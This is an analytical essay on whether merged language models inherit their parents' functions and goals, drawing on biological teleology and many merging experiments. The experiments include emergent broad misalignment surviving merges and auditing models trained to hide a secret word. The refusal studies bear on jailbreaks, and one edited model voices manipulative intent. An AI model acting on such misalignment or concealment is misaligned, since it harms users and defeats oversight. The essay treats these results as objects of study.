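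Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, replies that Arto does have a history of selection, because designing something is a way of selecting its parts for what they do. Only a thing formed by pure chance would lack functions. If gears thrown over a shoulder happened to land in the form of a clock, the result wouldn't be supposed to tell the time. Basl admits that philosophers have not worked out exactly how design selects, and that a designer's intention isn't enough by itself. Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, later objected to Basl's use of selection to explain what organisms are for.

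Kingma notes that engineers copy earlier designs, vary them and keep what works, so even an engineered cell that worked at the first attempt would descend from prototypes developed by trial and error. Most merges also reuse methods that worked before. But that history justifies attributing at most a general function to the method, such as preserving the parents' skills, which doesn't help us attribute a goal to the merged model where those skills conflict.

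Holm also objects to letting a designer's intention give a new thing its function, because someone could then declare that a piece of cardboard is for turning carbon dioxide into methane. Goldraij (2024), in *The nature of proper functions in the products of synthetic biology*, answers that real designers need relevant knowledge, and that the product has to match their intention at least roughly. This would rule out the cardboard, but it could also deny some merged models the functions their designers intended. If someone plans for the averaged Gemma model to grade, but it grades too badly to match that plan, then grading isn't its function and its failure isn't a malfunction. A looser requirement would let the failure count as a malfunction, but anyone who adopts it has to explain why the cardboard isn't simply a very bad catalyst.

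Goldraij's main example is a real organism, the bacterium JCVI-syn1.0, which researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made in 2010. They took the sequence of a natural bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*, from a computer file, chemically built a genome of about 1.1 million base pairs, and put it into a living cell. Goldraij argues that the new genes satisfy Millikan's conditions for being copies, since a change in the original sequence would have produced a matching change in the synthetic one. Each gene therefore keeps the function that natural selection gave its ancestors. It also gets a function from the researchers' plan, and the two functions coincide because the researchers planned to reproduce a working natural genome. The organism as a whole was the first of its kind, and Goldraij gives it only the function that its makers intended.

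JCVI-syn1.0 is a good precedent for models that contain exact copies of their parents' blocks. It suggests that parts keep their functions when copied through a computer file, while the functions of the new whole may have to come from somewhere else. But it is an easy case, because its makers wanted the genes to do what they had always done.

The OncoMouse, a laboratory mouse engineered to develop cancer, is a harder case. Evolution favoured mice that stayed healthy long enough to breed, but researchers keep only the OncoMouse lines that develop tumours. Kingma accepts that developing tumours is therefore functional for these mice, and suggests that they still seem ill because people compare them with other mice or imagine them in the wild. The averaged Gemma model likewise looks defective compared with the grading copy but fairly normal compared with the refusing copy. If the judgement depends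 on which comparison people choose, history alone doesn't settle whether the mouse or the model is defective.

### Blending and copying

Before biologists accepted Mendel's work on genes, many thought offspring blended their parents' traits, like mixed paint. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin used this idea against Darwin, arguing that breeding with ordinary animals would dilute a rare advantage before selection could spread it. Genes avoid this problem because parents pass them on whole. In the height example, one grandchild in sixteen has the first parent's versions of both genes, and another has the second parent's. With blending, every grandchild would be 100 cm tall and the original combinations would never return.

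*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that averaging models is blending inheritance. If training raised a weight by 0.20 in one parent out of ten and didn't change it in the others, the average raises it by only 0.02. The paper also analyses a child model that learns from the average of its parents' outputs. If a tenth of possible parents give a rare answer half the time and the rest never give it, the child's expected probability of giving it is 5%, however many parents it has. This result applies to averaged weights only by analogy, because a network's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights. For example, averaging the Gemma copies halved the changes from refusal training, but the averaged model still refused nearly as many jailbreaks as the refusing copy.

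In biology, historical theories rely on genes staying intact even when they are inactive. A hybrid can carry a gene that has no effect in its body but still has a function and can work again in a descendant. Blending also removes this kind of preservation, so the averaged Gemma model contains no intact but inactive version of the grading skill.

Developers' biological vocabulary can hide this difference. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a "crossover" step that takes a weighted average of two parents' task vectors, whereas in biological crossover chromosomes exchange whole segments. The M2N2 method of Abrantes and colleagues is closer to biological crossover because it cuts the list of weights at a chosen point and mixes the parents in different proportions on either side. The team found that these cuts improved the results.

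A gene is more like a block of weights that performs a recognisable job than like a single weight, which rarely does anything identifiable by itself. Copying such blocks whole, as DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera did with experts from R1, is therefore much closer to inheritance than averaging is. DARE can keep two parents' changes mostly separate. If it deletes a random 90% of each parent's changes, only 1% of weights receive changes from both. But that isn't enough to resemble inheritance, because DARE separates the changes weight by weight and scales up the ones that survive, so they aren't copies.

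Even so, sexual reproduction puts a gene into a new combination every generation, so selection favours genes that work well with many others. R1's experts, by contrast, trained alongside only one set of layers. In this respect a merged model is more like a hybrid of two species than an ordinary child, because the hybrid's genes evolved separately and may not work together.

The precedents are also about functions, and they help much less with goals. A mule has goals, such as reaching water, but it got them by inheriting genes, growing its own brain and learning from its own experience, not by combining its parents' goals. A merge combines networks that have already been trained, and no animal has a brain that is the average of two adult brains.

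## Controlled experiments on what merged models inherit

Researchers can merge trained networks repeatedly and choose how the parent networks differ. In a typical experiment, they merge parents with known training histories in several proportions and test each merged model. If replacing one parent changes a behaviour, the behaviour depends causally on that parent.

Causal inheritance of this kind doesn't by itself give a merged model its parent's functions or goals. A merged model can also inherit behaviour that no training favoured, just as a photocopier reproduces a coffee stain that isn't part of the message.

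### A by-product that both parents share

Zhou and Rodolà studied how merging affects "emergent" behaviours, meaning those the parents acquired as by-products of their training. Their main examples of parents were LoRA adapters that other researchers had trained on either bad medical advice or risky financial advice. The two kinds of adapter differ in their trained behaviour but share a by-product called broad misalignment, in which the model gives harmful answers to general questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

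The team used adapters for two language models, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. They asked eight general questions and eight close counterparts in the adapter's own field. One general question was how to make a quick buck, and its medical counterpart was how a doctor could make one. An AI judge rated the answers, and the team calculated the share of coherent answers that were misaligned.

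They then merged the medical adapter with either the financial one or a benign adapter trained for an unrelated task. The table shows the share of the broad misalignment that remained after each merge.

| Partner's mixing weight | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
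| 0.3 | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

A score of 100% means that the merged model misbehaved as often as the weighted average of its parents if the partner was misaligned, or as often as the harmful parent alone if the partner was benign. Merges of two misaligned parents kept 83–96% at every mixing weight the team tried. Zhou and Rodolà cite earlier work that traced this sort of misalignment to a common direction in a model's internal activity. If both adapters shift the model's activity in that direction, averaging them would weaken the shift very little.

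Whether this supports the common-ground answer, on which a merged model inherits only what every parent's training favoured, depends on how we describe that training. One parent's training favoured bad medical advice, and the other's favoured risky financial advice. If neither favoured misbehaving in general, the merged model inherits its broad misalignment causally, like the coffee stain, and misbehaving is not one of its functions. But if both favoured harmful advice, then harmful answers to general questions are one more instance of what they favoured. Both descriptions fit the training data, and measuring which traits survive merging cannot show which is right.

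### When only one parent is misaligned

Merging with a benign adapter weakened both the narrow harm a model was trained on and the broad misalignment that came with it, but the narrow harm weakened more slowly. In the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, giving the benign adapter a mixing weight of 0.4 left 37% of the narrow medical harm but only 10% of the broad misalignment. Across four harmful adapters and seven mixing weights, a significantly larger share of the narrow harm remained in 22 of 28 comparisons, and a significantly smaller share in none. The pattern held when the team replaced the benign adapter merged with the Llama adapters with one trained for mathematics or one trained for retrieval.

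These figures are a problem for the dominant-parent answer, according to which a merged model has the functions of its most influential parent. When the benign adapter had a mixing weight of 0.4, the harmful one had 0.6. The team had also scaled the benign adapter's changes to the same length as the harmful adapter's in each part of the network, so the harmful adapter contributed the larger change to the merged model. Yet the merged model lost most of the harmful behaviour, whereas 60% would have remained if behaviour were proportional to mixing weight.

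This effect occurred even without a trained partner. Merging in an adapter of random numbers also weakened the broad misalignment faster than the narrow harm, and so did shrinking the harmful adapter without any partner. But a partner's training can matter a great deal in other conditions. When the team stopped matching lengths, giving the retrieval adapter a mixing weight of just 0.1 removed both kinds of harm.

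Zhou and Rodolà traced the difference in survival to redundancy. They deleted random entries from each harmful adapter's changes, without merging. With 60% of the entries left, the narrow harm kept about 30% of its strength in Qwen and 20% in Llama, while the broad misalignment never kept more than about 10%. The size of the entries also mattered. In Qwen, keeping the largest quarter preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow harm, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither.

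Knowing which behaviour a parent's training targeted therefore helps predict which behaviour will last longer. But this doesn't show that the behaviour lasted longer because it was the target. The medical questions also resemble the adapter's training examples more closely than the general questions do, so a weakened adapter may affect the model's answers to them more easily.

A developer could test a merged model on general questions, find little misalignment and release it with much of the narrow harm intact. On the choice-of-merge answer, if people kept this merge because it seemed harmless, giving harmless answers would be one of its functions. Its bad medical advice would then be a malfunction, even though one parent's training favoured it.

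All these merges combined adapters, so the results may not hold when developers average every weight of two models. The misalignment rates also depend on an AI judge. It agreed fairly well with a second AI judge from another company on 621 answers (0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and with one human rater on 62 answers (0.80). Changing the judge's cut-off points left 19 to 22 of the 28 comparisons significant and never reversed a significant one. The evidence is somewhat stronger for medical advice than for financial advice, because Zhou and Rodolà had to write the finance questions themselves.

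### A skill that needed joint training

The same paper tests whether merging can produce a by-product skill that neither parent has much of. The parents are "activation oracles", adapters that let a language model read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One parent had learned to answer yes-or-no questions about that activity, and the other had learned to answer questions about the examined model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A third oracle had trained on both tasks together.

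The team then used each oracle to audit models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, a task none of the oracles had trained on. On prompts where the base model didn't already reveal the word, the jointly trained oracle found it 23.7% of the time, and neither parent exceeded 9.5%. Merged oracles scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, depending on the method and mixing weights. The best merge recovered 53% of the joint oracle's performance at finding secret words, compared with 84% on the yes-or-no task.

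To find out why, Zhou and Rodolà asked how much of the joint oracle's task vector any weighted sum of the parents' task vectors could reproduce. They looked for the coefficients α and β that make this squared distance as small as possible:

‖τ_joint − α·τA − β·τB‖²

Suppose the parents' task vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the joint task vector is (1, 1, 2). The best weighted sum is (1, 1, 0), which accounts for one third of the joint vector's squared length (2 of 6). No choice of α and β can make the third component nonzero, because it is 0 in both parents' vectors.

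The real figures are similar. The best weighted sum of the parents' vectors captured 37% of the joint vector's squared length in Qwen3-8B and 30% in Gemma-2-9B. Using separate coefficients for each part of the network raised these figures by only three percentage points. Most of what joint training changed was therefore outside what these weighted sums could produce. The parents' vectors were almost at right angles, so this wasn't because they cancelled each other out.

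Adding the missing part to the base model alone uncovered no secret words. But when the team gradually added it to the best weighted sum in Qwen, the success rate rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%.

Zhou and Rodolà's geometry shows that no weighted sum can reproduce these particular weights. This is narrower than their conclusion that merging cannot create such a skill, because quite different weights might have the same skill, as (1, 1) and (4, ¼) do in the two-weight network. The evidence for the broader conclusion therefore comes only from the merges they tested, the best of which slightly outperformed both parents. The result also doesn't rule out new behaviour in general, since averaging (2, 0) and (0, 2) produces an output that neither parent gives.

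A historical theorist who only listed what training favoured would give the merged and joint oracles the same list, because both come from training on the same two tasks. Yet the joint oracle is about twice as good at finding secret words. The merged oracle's weakness is not a malfunction on any account based on its parents' training, because no training favoured finding secret words. It could become one if someone merged the oracles to audit models, or kept the merged oracle for that purpose.

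### Refusal, grading and the choice of method

A behaviour that only one parent learned can persist after merging. In the Gemma experiment, only one parent had learned to refuse jailbreaks, yet the evenly averaged model still refused most of them. Two differences from the misalignment experiment probably matter: the training targeted refusal itself, and the refusal task vector was much longer than the grading one.

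Choudhary and colleagues also merged the same two parents using three other methods: SLERP, TIES, and a combination of DARE and TIES. SLERP follows an arc between the parents' weights instead of a straight line. The team repeated every merge with the second refusing parent, whose training data matched the grading parent's in size.

| Method | Grades correct, full refusal data | Jailbreaks refused, full refusal data | Grades correct, matched data | Jailbreaks refused, matched data |
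|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

With the full refusal data, the dominant-parent answer fits well, because every method kept most of the refusing and almost none of the grading. TIES and DARE with TIES both favour larger changes, and where the parents' changes to a weight went in opposite directions, the refusing parent's direction prevailed 73.5% of the time.

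The matched data make this answer less plausible. The new refusing parent refused 77.0% of jailbreaks on its own. Merging with DARE and TIES reduced that rate to 29.2%, almost the same as the original Gemma's 28.7%, while merging with TIES alone preserved most of it. Both merges used the same parents and mixing weights, so which parent dominates depends partly on the merging method. A theorist who accepts this answer therefore has to include the method in the model's history.

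The merging rule also affected how much broad misalignment remained after merging. Zhou and Rodolà found that in Qwen, with a benign partner at a mixing weight of 0.1, a plain merge kept 85% of the misalignment, whereas TIES kept 48%.

Choudhary and colleagues also compared which attention heads each model needed. The grading parent needed 76 of the 104 heads. Each merge of the full-data parents still needed 49% to 65% of those 76, but none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly. This counts against the part-by-part answer, which says that each part keeps the function it had in its parent. A head can remain necessary after merging even if its altered weights give it a different function.

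The grading score is hard to interpret. The original Gemma model got only 0.3% right, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, probably because it seldom replied with a bare grade. A low score can therefore mean that a model can't tell how harmful a prompt is, or that it can tell but refuses instead of giving a number. In the second case, the averaged model would have inherited some of the grading parent's ability but not its habit of giving the grade. The experiment measured only the models' replies, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also tested only one pair of parents in one small model.

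In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues merged a general-purpose model with a less safe specialist model. They used an evolutionary search to set the merging coefficients. One version scored only specialist knowledge, while the other also scored how well the merged model reproduced its parents' refusals of dangerous requests.

| Parents | Parents' safety scores | Merge chosen for knowledge | Merge chosen for knowledge and refusals |
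|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and MAmmoTH, a science and mathematics model | 91.5 and 64.8 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3 and OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model | 97.9 and 48.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |

These merges used TIES. Adding refusals to the search did not lower the specialists' accuracy, which rose from 52.0% to 54.2% in science and from 73.2% to 73.6% in biomedicine. The second Llama merge was nearly as safe as its safer parent, contrary to the paper's subtitle's claim that one bad model spoils the bunch.

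This is the clearest experimental support for the choice-of-merge answer. Each pair of searches used the same parents and the same method of combining them, and the criterion for choosing a merge made a difference of more than 16 points in safety. In the second search, refusals helped determine which merge won, so a historical theorist can treat refusing as one of the winner's functions, although the parents' histories still explain how the winner is able to refuse.

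### Parents with different rewards

None of the parent models discussed so far is a strong candidate for having a goal in Butlin's sense, because imitation training produced most of their behaviour. In 2023 experiments that are now mainly of historical interest, Rame and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train each parent on a different reward. They compared merges of these parents with models trained directly on a weighted mixture of the rewards.

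For summaries, the researchers plotted a curve of the trade-offs that merging and mixed-reward training could each offer, then measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, so a smaller number is better. On news articles, merging scored 0.367, slightly worse than the 0.340 of mixed-reward training. On Reddit posts, merging was slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. In image captioning, the two tied at 0.140. Merging took much less training, because two runs supplied every point on its curve, while mixed-reward training needed a new run for each mixture of rewards.

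*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) later found similar results when comparing the two approaches on three tasks with three rewards each. It also improved on both with a method that trains the parents for a few steps, merges them, restarts every parent from the merged model and repeats.

| Task | Merge once at the end | Train on the mixed reward | Alternate merging and training |
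|---|---|---|---|
| Designing small molecules | 1.306 | 1.291 | 1.402 |
| Designing DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 0.473 | 0.453 | 0.485 |

The scores are average rewards, except for the summary score, which also includes a standard measure of overlap with a reference summary. Alternating gave the best average every time, although the molecules it produced scored less evenly across the three rewards.

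These three methods can be ordered by how often the parents merge. In the simplest form of gradient descent, merging after every step has the same effect as training on the mixed reward. Merging only once, at the end, produces the kind of merge Rame and colleagues made. Ghari and colleagues got their best results by merging every 4 to 40 steps.

This is a problem for the fresh-start answer, on which a merged model has no functions until someone trains it or selects it over rivals. Ordinary mixed-reward training can be described as a long series of merges, with no training after the last one. If every merge erased the history before it, a network trained this way would end up with no functions. A defender could say that merges count as training when they happen often enough, but the arithmetic doesn't set a threshold for how often that is.

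### One weighted goal or two goals?

Rame and colleagues also trained simulated humanoids to walk, which is a better case for goals than summarising, because each movement affects what the humanoid can do next. The reward was its speed minus a penalty for effort:

reward = speed − α × (sum of squared actions)

One parent trained with α = 0 and learned a risky walk, while the other trained with α = 1 and learned a cautious one. Merging them gave a smooth range of compromises, but a humanoid trained directly with α = 0.5 did slightly better than the merges.

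The average of the two rewards is the same formula with α = 0.5. The cautious parent's reward also has two terms, so it would be odd to say that a humanoid trained on the average has two goals just because its reward has two terms. Serving two rewards at once is therefore not enough to count as having two goals. Similarly, a person who chooses a flat for both its rent and its distance from work may be pursuing one goal, a good place to live.

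Rame and colleagues proved that if the merges between two parents include all the best available trade-offs between the two rewards, then for any weighted sum of those rewards, some merge maximises that sum. Attributing one weighted goal to such a merge predicts its behaviour as well as attributing two goals to it.

Merges don't always reach the best trade-offs, however. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two weights, x and y, and these rewards:

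r1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²
r2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

A parent trained on r1 ends at (1, 1), and one trained on r2 ends at (3, −1). Their average is (2, 0), where the mean of the two rewards is −3.5. The mean is highest at (2, −0.6), where it is −2.6. Plain averaging misses this point because it doesn't account for the second reward penalising errors in y four times as heavily as the first, which moves the best compromise closer to y = −1.

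The average, (2, 0), isn't the best point for any other weighting of the rewards either, because both rewards are higher at (1.6, −0.26). There, r1 is about −1.95 and r2 about −4.15, compared with −2 and −5 at the average. This doesn't show that the merged model has two goals, because a system that pursued one weighted goal imperfectly could end up at the same point.

Xie and colleagues' remedy is to train each parent on a blend of the rewards, 60% of one and 40% of the other. The average of those parents is about (2, −0.58), very close to the best point. Because both parents' training now favours both rewards, the common-ground answer can give the merged model a standard that includes both, whereas it would include neither if each parent were trained on a single reward.

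A historical theorist can distinguish a merged model from one trained on the mixed reward, even when the two behave identically. Mixed-reward training corrected the model whenever it gave up too much speed to save effort, or spent too much effort to gain speed. The merged model's trade-off between speed and effort came from λ, and no training ever favoured it. Rame and colleagues propose choosing λ by testing merges against a user's own preferences, and that choice could supply the missing history. If someone simply sets λ to 0.5, the partial-indeterminacy answer seems more apt. On that answer, the merged humanoid is supposed to walk fast and to save effort, but there is no settled fact about how much of one it should give up for the other.

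An internal test might show that the merged humanoid's two goals correspond to something in its network as well as to terms in its parents' rewards. It would show this if researchers could remove whatever makes the humanoid seek speed and found that it still economised on effort in the same way.

### Personality traits turned up, combined and subtracted

A model's goals are easy to confuse with the way it talks about itself. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on dialogues that showed a high or low level of one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. They added the resulting task vectors to the original model at different strengths. They then interviewed each model with a standard personality questionnaire and had an OpenAI model score its answers from 1 to 5.

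The strength of a single trait had a correlation above 0.9 with the coefficient. Agreeableness, for example, ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. When the team added vectors for all five traits at once, the average correlation fell to about 0.58, though randomly deleting some of the changes with DARE raised it to 0.65. All ten vectors, even those for opposite traits, pointed in partly similar directions, which suggests they shared changes unrelated to any one trait.

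Subtraction showed more clearly what the vectors share. Subtracting the vector for high extraversion lowered the extraversion score from 2.80 to 1.35, as intended. Subtracting a vector for a low level of a trait should raise the score, but in Sun and colleagues' figures all five scores fell below the original model's, and agreeableness went from 4.24 to 3.60. They nevertheless describe the result as an increase. The edited models also said things like "As an AI, I do not have feelings", so subtraction seems to have removed some of the habit of talking like a person. A theorist therefore can't assume that subtracting a parent gives the merged model the opposite of that parent's function.

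The traits may owe more to the base model than to the fine-tuning. When Sun and colleagues told the base model to adopt a trait, its internal states closely resembled those of the copy fine-tuned to have it. Vectors made from English dialogues also changed the personality of models fine-tuned for Korean and Chinese. The team concludes that the vectors bring out traits the base model could already express. If so, explaining the traits only by the parents' separate fine-tuning leaves out much of what caused them. Pre-training doesn't supply a simple purpose either, because the base model learned from writing by people of many different temperaments.

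A coefficient above 1 makes a trait stronger than it was in any parent. At double strength, the model with low agreeableness told the user, "you're just a pawn in my game", and said it would use people to get ahead. The hostility grew with the coefficient, so the inheritance was clearly causal. But the fine-tuning was imitation, which on Butlin's account gives a model no goals, and the test measured only what the model said about itself. Testing whether it pursues its own advantage would require giving it multi-step choices in which helping itself and helping the user take different actions.

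### Repetition as a candidate new behaviour

Most of these experiments track behaviour that a parent model already had, but damaged text may be an exception. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) merged language models to better match human preferences, using 16 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They found that the merged models' writing could break down in places even when their overall performance seemed to improve.

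*LED-Merging* (2025) gives examples of such breakdowns. One merge of a Llama chat model with mathematics and coding specialists repeated a phrase about "2 weeks" whatever the question was. Another merged model gave the right answer and then repeated it many times.

*DARTS* (Sharma, Padala and Subramanian, 2026) describes a process that could cause this. A merged model's internal states drift away from those of its parents. Because a language model uses its processing of earlier words when it produces later ones, the drift accumulates as the text gets longer. It does the most harm where several next words are plausible, since a small shift there can change the text that follows. A merged model might therefore look normal in tests that need only short answers and still go wrong in longer ones.

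The repetition is new behaviour only if the parents don't repeat themselves when given the same prompts. Language models sometimes repeat themselves without any merging, so a merge may only make an existing tendency worse. Even if the behaviour is new, it needn't come from an interaction between the parents' changes, since Zhu found that each parent's changes can cause the damage on their own.

The common-ground answer handles this case best. Every parent's training favoured coherent text, so endless repetition is an error whether or not any parent repeated itself. Under the fresh-start answer, repetition in a new merge isn't an error, and later selection might not make it one. The search for a Japanese mathematics model checked only the last number and the language, so a merge that kept repeating the right number would not have scored lower, and the repetition would be a side effect of successful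 selection.

New behaviour of this kind is also poor evidence of a new goal. We expect a system with a goal to find another route to it when something blocks the first. Nothing in these examples suggests that the merged model would do this to keep writing about two weeks.

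## Released models made by merging

Researchers made most of the merges described so far as experiments, but developers also release merged models for people to use. One of the largest is DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, the merge of R1 and V3-0324, which the German company TNG Technology Consulting released in 2025. By late May of that year, the model was processing nearly 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day on one hosting service.

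### R1's experts with V3-0324's router

In 58 of the Chimera's 61 layers, a small component called the router sends each token to 8 of the 256 routed experts. The remaining weights, such as those in the attention blocks, process every token. The routed experts come from R1 and the router comes from V3-0324, so the router was not trained with these experts, although both descend from an earlier model, V3.

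R1's share of the Chimera depends on how one counts. Each model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for any one token, with only one routed expert in 32 active. Those figures imply that the routed experts, which came from R1, contain about 654 billion weights, or roughly 97% of the Chimera. But for any one token, the Chimera uses about 20 billion weights from R1 and nearly 17 billion from V3-0324, so R1 supplies only about 55% of the weights in use.

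The claim that the Chimera matches R1 while writing about 40% fewer tokens rests on three tests: MT-Bench (conversation), AIME-2024 (competition mathematics) and BigCodeBench (programming). Klagges and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are not fully comprehensive, and they were testing their own company's product.

They also made a series of merges in which R1's share of the weights rose from 0 to 1. This is a good test of the dominant-parent answer because, if that answer is right, R1 should take over from V3-0324 at some point in the series. Ability, measured as the average of the mathematics and conversation scores, rose gradually, while the length of the responses rose steeply near an equal mix.

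A third behaviour changed almost all at once as R1's share increased. R1 writes a closing tag between its reasoning and its answer, and V3-0324 doesn't. The team forced every response to begin with the opening tag, then counted how many contained the closing one. Models with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually produced it, and those with less generally did not.

Dominance seems to be a property of particular behaviours rather than of the whole model, so the 0.504 threshold for using the tag doesn't show that R1 dominates overall. The threshold was about the same when the team merged only the routed experts, but those models wrote much less than full merges did. A model can therefore use the tag as R1 does while writing much less than R1, and ability has no obvious point at which R1 takes over.

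The part-by-part answer works better here. In another experiment, the team mixed the parents equally but used V3-0324's weights for any block in which the parents differed by less than a set threshold. As they raised the threshold, the attention blocks reverted to V3-0324's weights, but ability fell only when many routed experts reverted too. This suggests that R1's reasoning ability depends mainly on its routed experts, although it doesn't establish what those experts are supposed to do in the Chimera.

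### Why a threshold need not mark a change of goal

A small, smooth change in a model's weights can produce a sudden change in what it writes. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the probability of choosing one token over another depends on the gap between their scores. Suppose that, where the reasoning could end, the closing tag's score exceeds its only rival's by 500·(λ − 0.504), where λ is R1's share. The slope of 500 is invented, but the formula for the probability is standard:

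probability of the tag = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

At λ = 0.49 the probability is about 0.1%, at 0.50 it is 12%, and at 0.51 it is 95%. The score rises linearly throughout, and nothing else in the model has to change at 0.504.

The tag is also a matter of format. If the model had switched goals, we would expect many of its choices to change together and favour a different outcome, but its ability to solve problems didn't jump. The test may exaggerate the contrast, because forcing an opening tag on a model that is mostly V3-0324 puts it in an unfamiliar situation, and it could fail to close the tag simply because it hasn't learned the convention.

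Whether the Chimera's compact reasoning is new behaviour depends on how finely one describes it. R1 reasons at length and V3-0324 answers briefly, so an intermediate length is a mixture of old behaviours. Neither parent combined R1's ability with reasoning of that length, but the parents already had the separate traits. Klagges and colleagues also call the reasoning surprisingly orderly, but they don't measure this. One could compare the Chimera's reasoning with the shortest of many attempts by R1 at the same problem. If the two look alike, merging has only made an existing behaviour more common. On the choice-of-merge answer, brevity could be one of the Chimera's functions whether or not it is new, because TNG was looking for a good trade-off between ability and cost.

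### Merging models that think with models that answer directly

*The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar transition at a different share. It used two pairs of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, one pair with 4 billion weights and the other with 30 billion. Each pair had a "thinking" model, which reasons at length, and a model that answers directly. As the thinking model's share increased, accuracy and output length rose slowly at first, then rapidly between about 0.6 and 0.7. So the Chimera's threshold near one half doesn't reflect a general rule that the parent with the larger share determines the merged model's behavior.

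The transition also came later on harder tests. For the larger pair, most of the gain on the AIME 2024 mathematics test came between shares of 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder AIME 2025, it came between 0.61 and 0.65, and on HMMT 2025, the hardest of the three, scores began to improve significantly only around 0.69. A change of goal would be an odd explanation, because the model would have to adopt the new goal for easy problems before hard ones.

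Gradually improving reliability explains the pattern more simply. Suppose a problem requires a number of reasoning steps, all of which have to be right:

| Chance that each step is right | Problems of 10 steps solved | Problems of 50 steps solved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

The success rate on long problems stays near zero until each step is very reliable, and then it rises quickly. Real models can correct their mistakes, so the true relationship is less simple.

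Some merges were more accurate than the thinking parent and wrote less, including the smaller pair's merge at a share of 0.8 and the larger pair's at 0.7. Lan and colleagues suggest that merging approximates a checkpoint partway along a training path from the direct model to the thinking one. If so, later training made the thinking model wordier without improving its results on these tests, and merging undoes some of that. But they note that Alibaba's actual training took a different route. The checkpoint that the merge resembles may never have existed, so a historical theorist can't treat it as an ancestor.

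The merges worked surprisingly well given how different the parents were. The distance between the two models was 7.9% of the direct model's overall weight size in the smaller pair and 3.8% in the larger, compared with about 0.6% in two earlier successful merges. Even copying only the most different weights from the thinking model into the direct model produced working models. The merges sometimes mixed the two styles of answer or left stray reasoning tags in the text, which lowered their creative writing scores. Presumably neither parent's training favoured stray tags, so they can count as errors under the common-ground answer.

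### Merging strangers' models

Hobbyists and companies can also merge models that other people have published. For *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected 12 published fine-tunes of each of four base models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Qwen. They merged random selections of these fine-tunes and gave the merged models 16 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the results for models merged by task arithmetic, averaged over the four base models.

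| Fine-tunes merged | Share that beat the base model | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merge) | 25% | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

Most of the fine-tunes did worse than their base models on these tests, but every merge of six or more did better. The gain is small and depends on the method. Iso-C, one of the five other methods, lowered accuracy by an average of 5.36 points when it combined all 12 fine-tunes. Since the fine-tunes were selected at random, nobody chose these merges for their scores. Under the choice-of-merge answer, the improvement therefore can't be one of the merges' functions, and the parents' training doesn't clearly make it one either.

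Hitit and colleagues also report that merges beat the best single fine-tune for three of the four base models. This claim is doubtful for the two Qwen models, because in the paper's figures 75% of one model's individual fine-tunes and 67% of the other's beat the supposed best one. For the Llama models, merging all 12 fine-tunes beat the best one by 0.82 points on the smaller model but fell 0.58 points short on the larger.

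The smaller Llama model's 12 fine-tunes include one trained for safety and an "abliterated" one, whose maker had removed its tendency to refuse requests. Their merge would be a good case for studying what happens when parents' training histories conflict, but the 16 tests measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the merged model refuses dangerous requests.

### Parents trained for merging

A developer that merges its own specialists can prepare them for merging. When Cohere built Command A, a 111-billion-weight model that it merged twice and then trained further, it looked for "collisions" by leaving out one specialist at a time and checking whether the others' skills improved. To prevent collisions, Cohere added some data from other fields to each specialist's training. It found that consistency between specialists mattered more than having the best possible version of each. The parents'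 histories therefore overlap by design, which gives the common-ground answer a broader basis.

Cohere's staff chose the mixing weights by hand and by trying small variations, guided by about 500 measurements. The choice-of-merge answer is hard to apply here because it is unclear which of those measurements determined the final weights. On average, the merged model scored 1.8% below the specialists, with the largest drop in code. A little further training at a low learning rate brought many scores back to the specialists' level or higher.

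The final training, which Cohere calls polishing, changed how people rated the answers. Human judges compared Command A with OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after this stage, with ties counting as half a win:

| Type of request | Win rate before polishing | Win rate after polishing |
|---|---|---|
| General | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Code | 30.0% | 46.8% |

Cohere also says that polishing did more than any other stage to make Command A respond safely and helpfully. By that account, the model's refusals come more from polishing than from its safety specialist.

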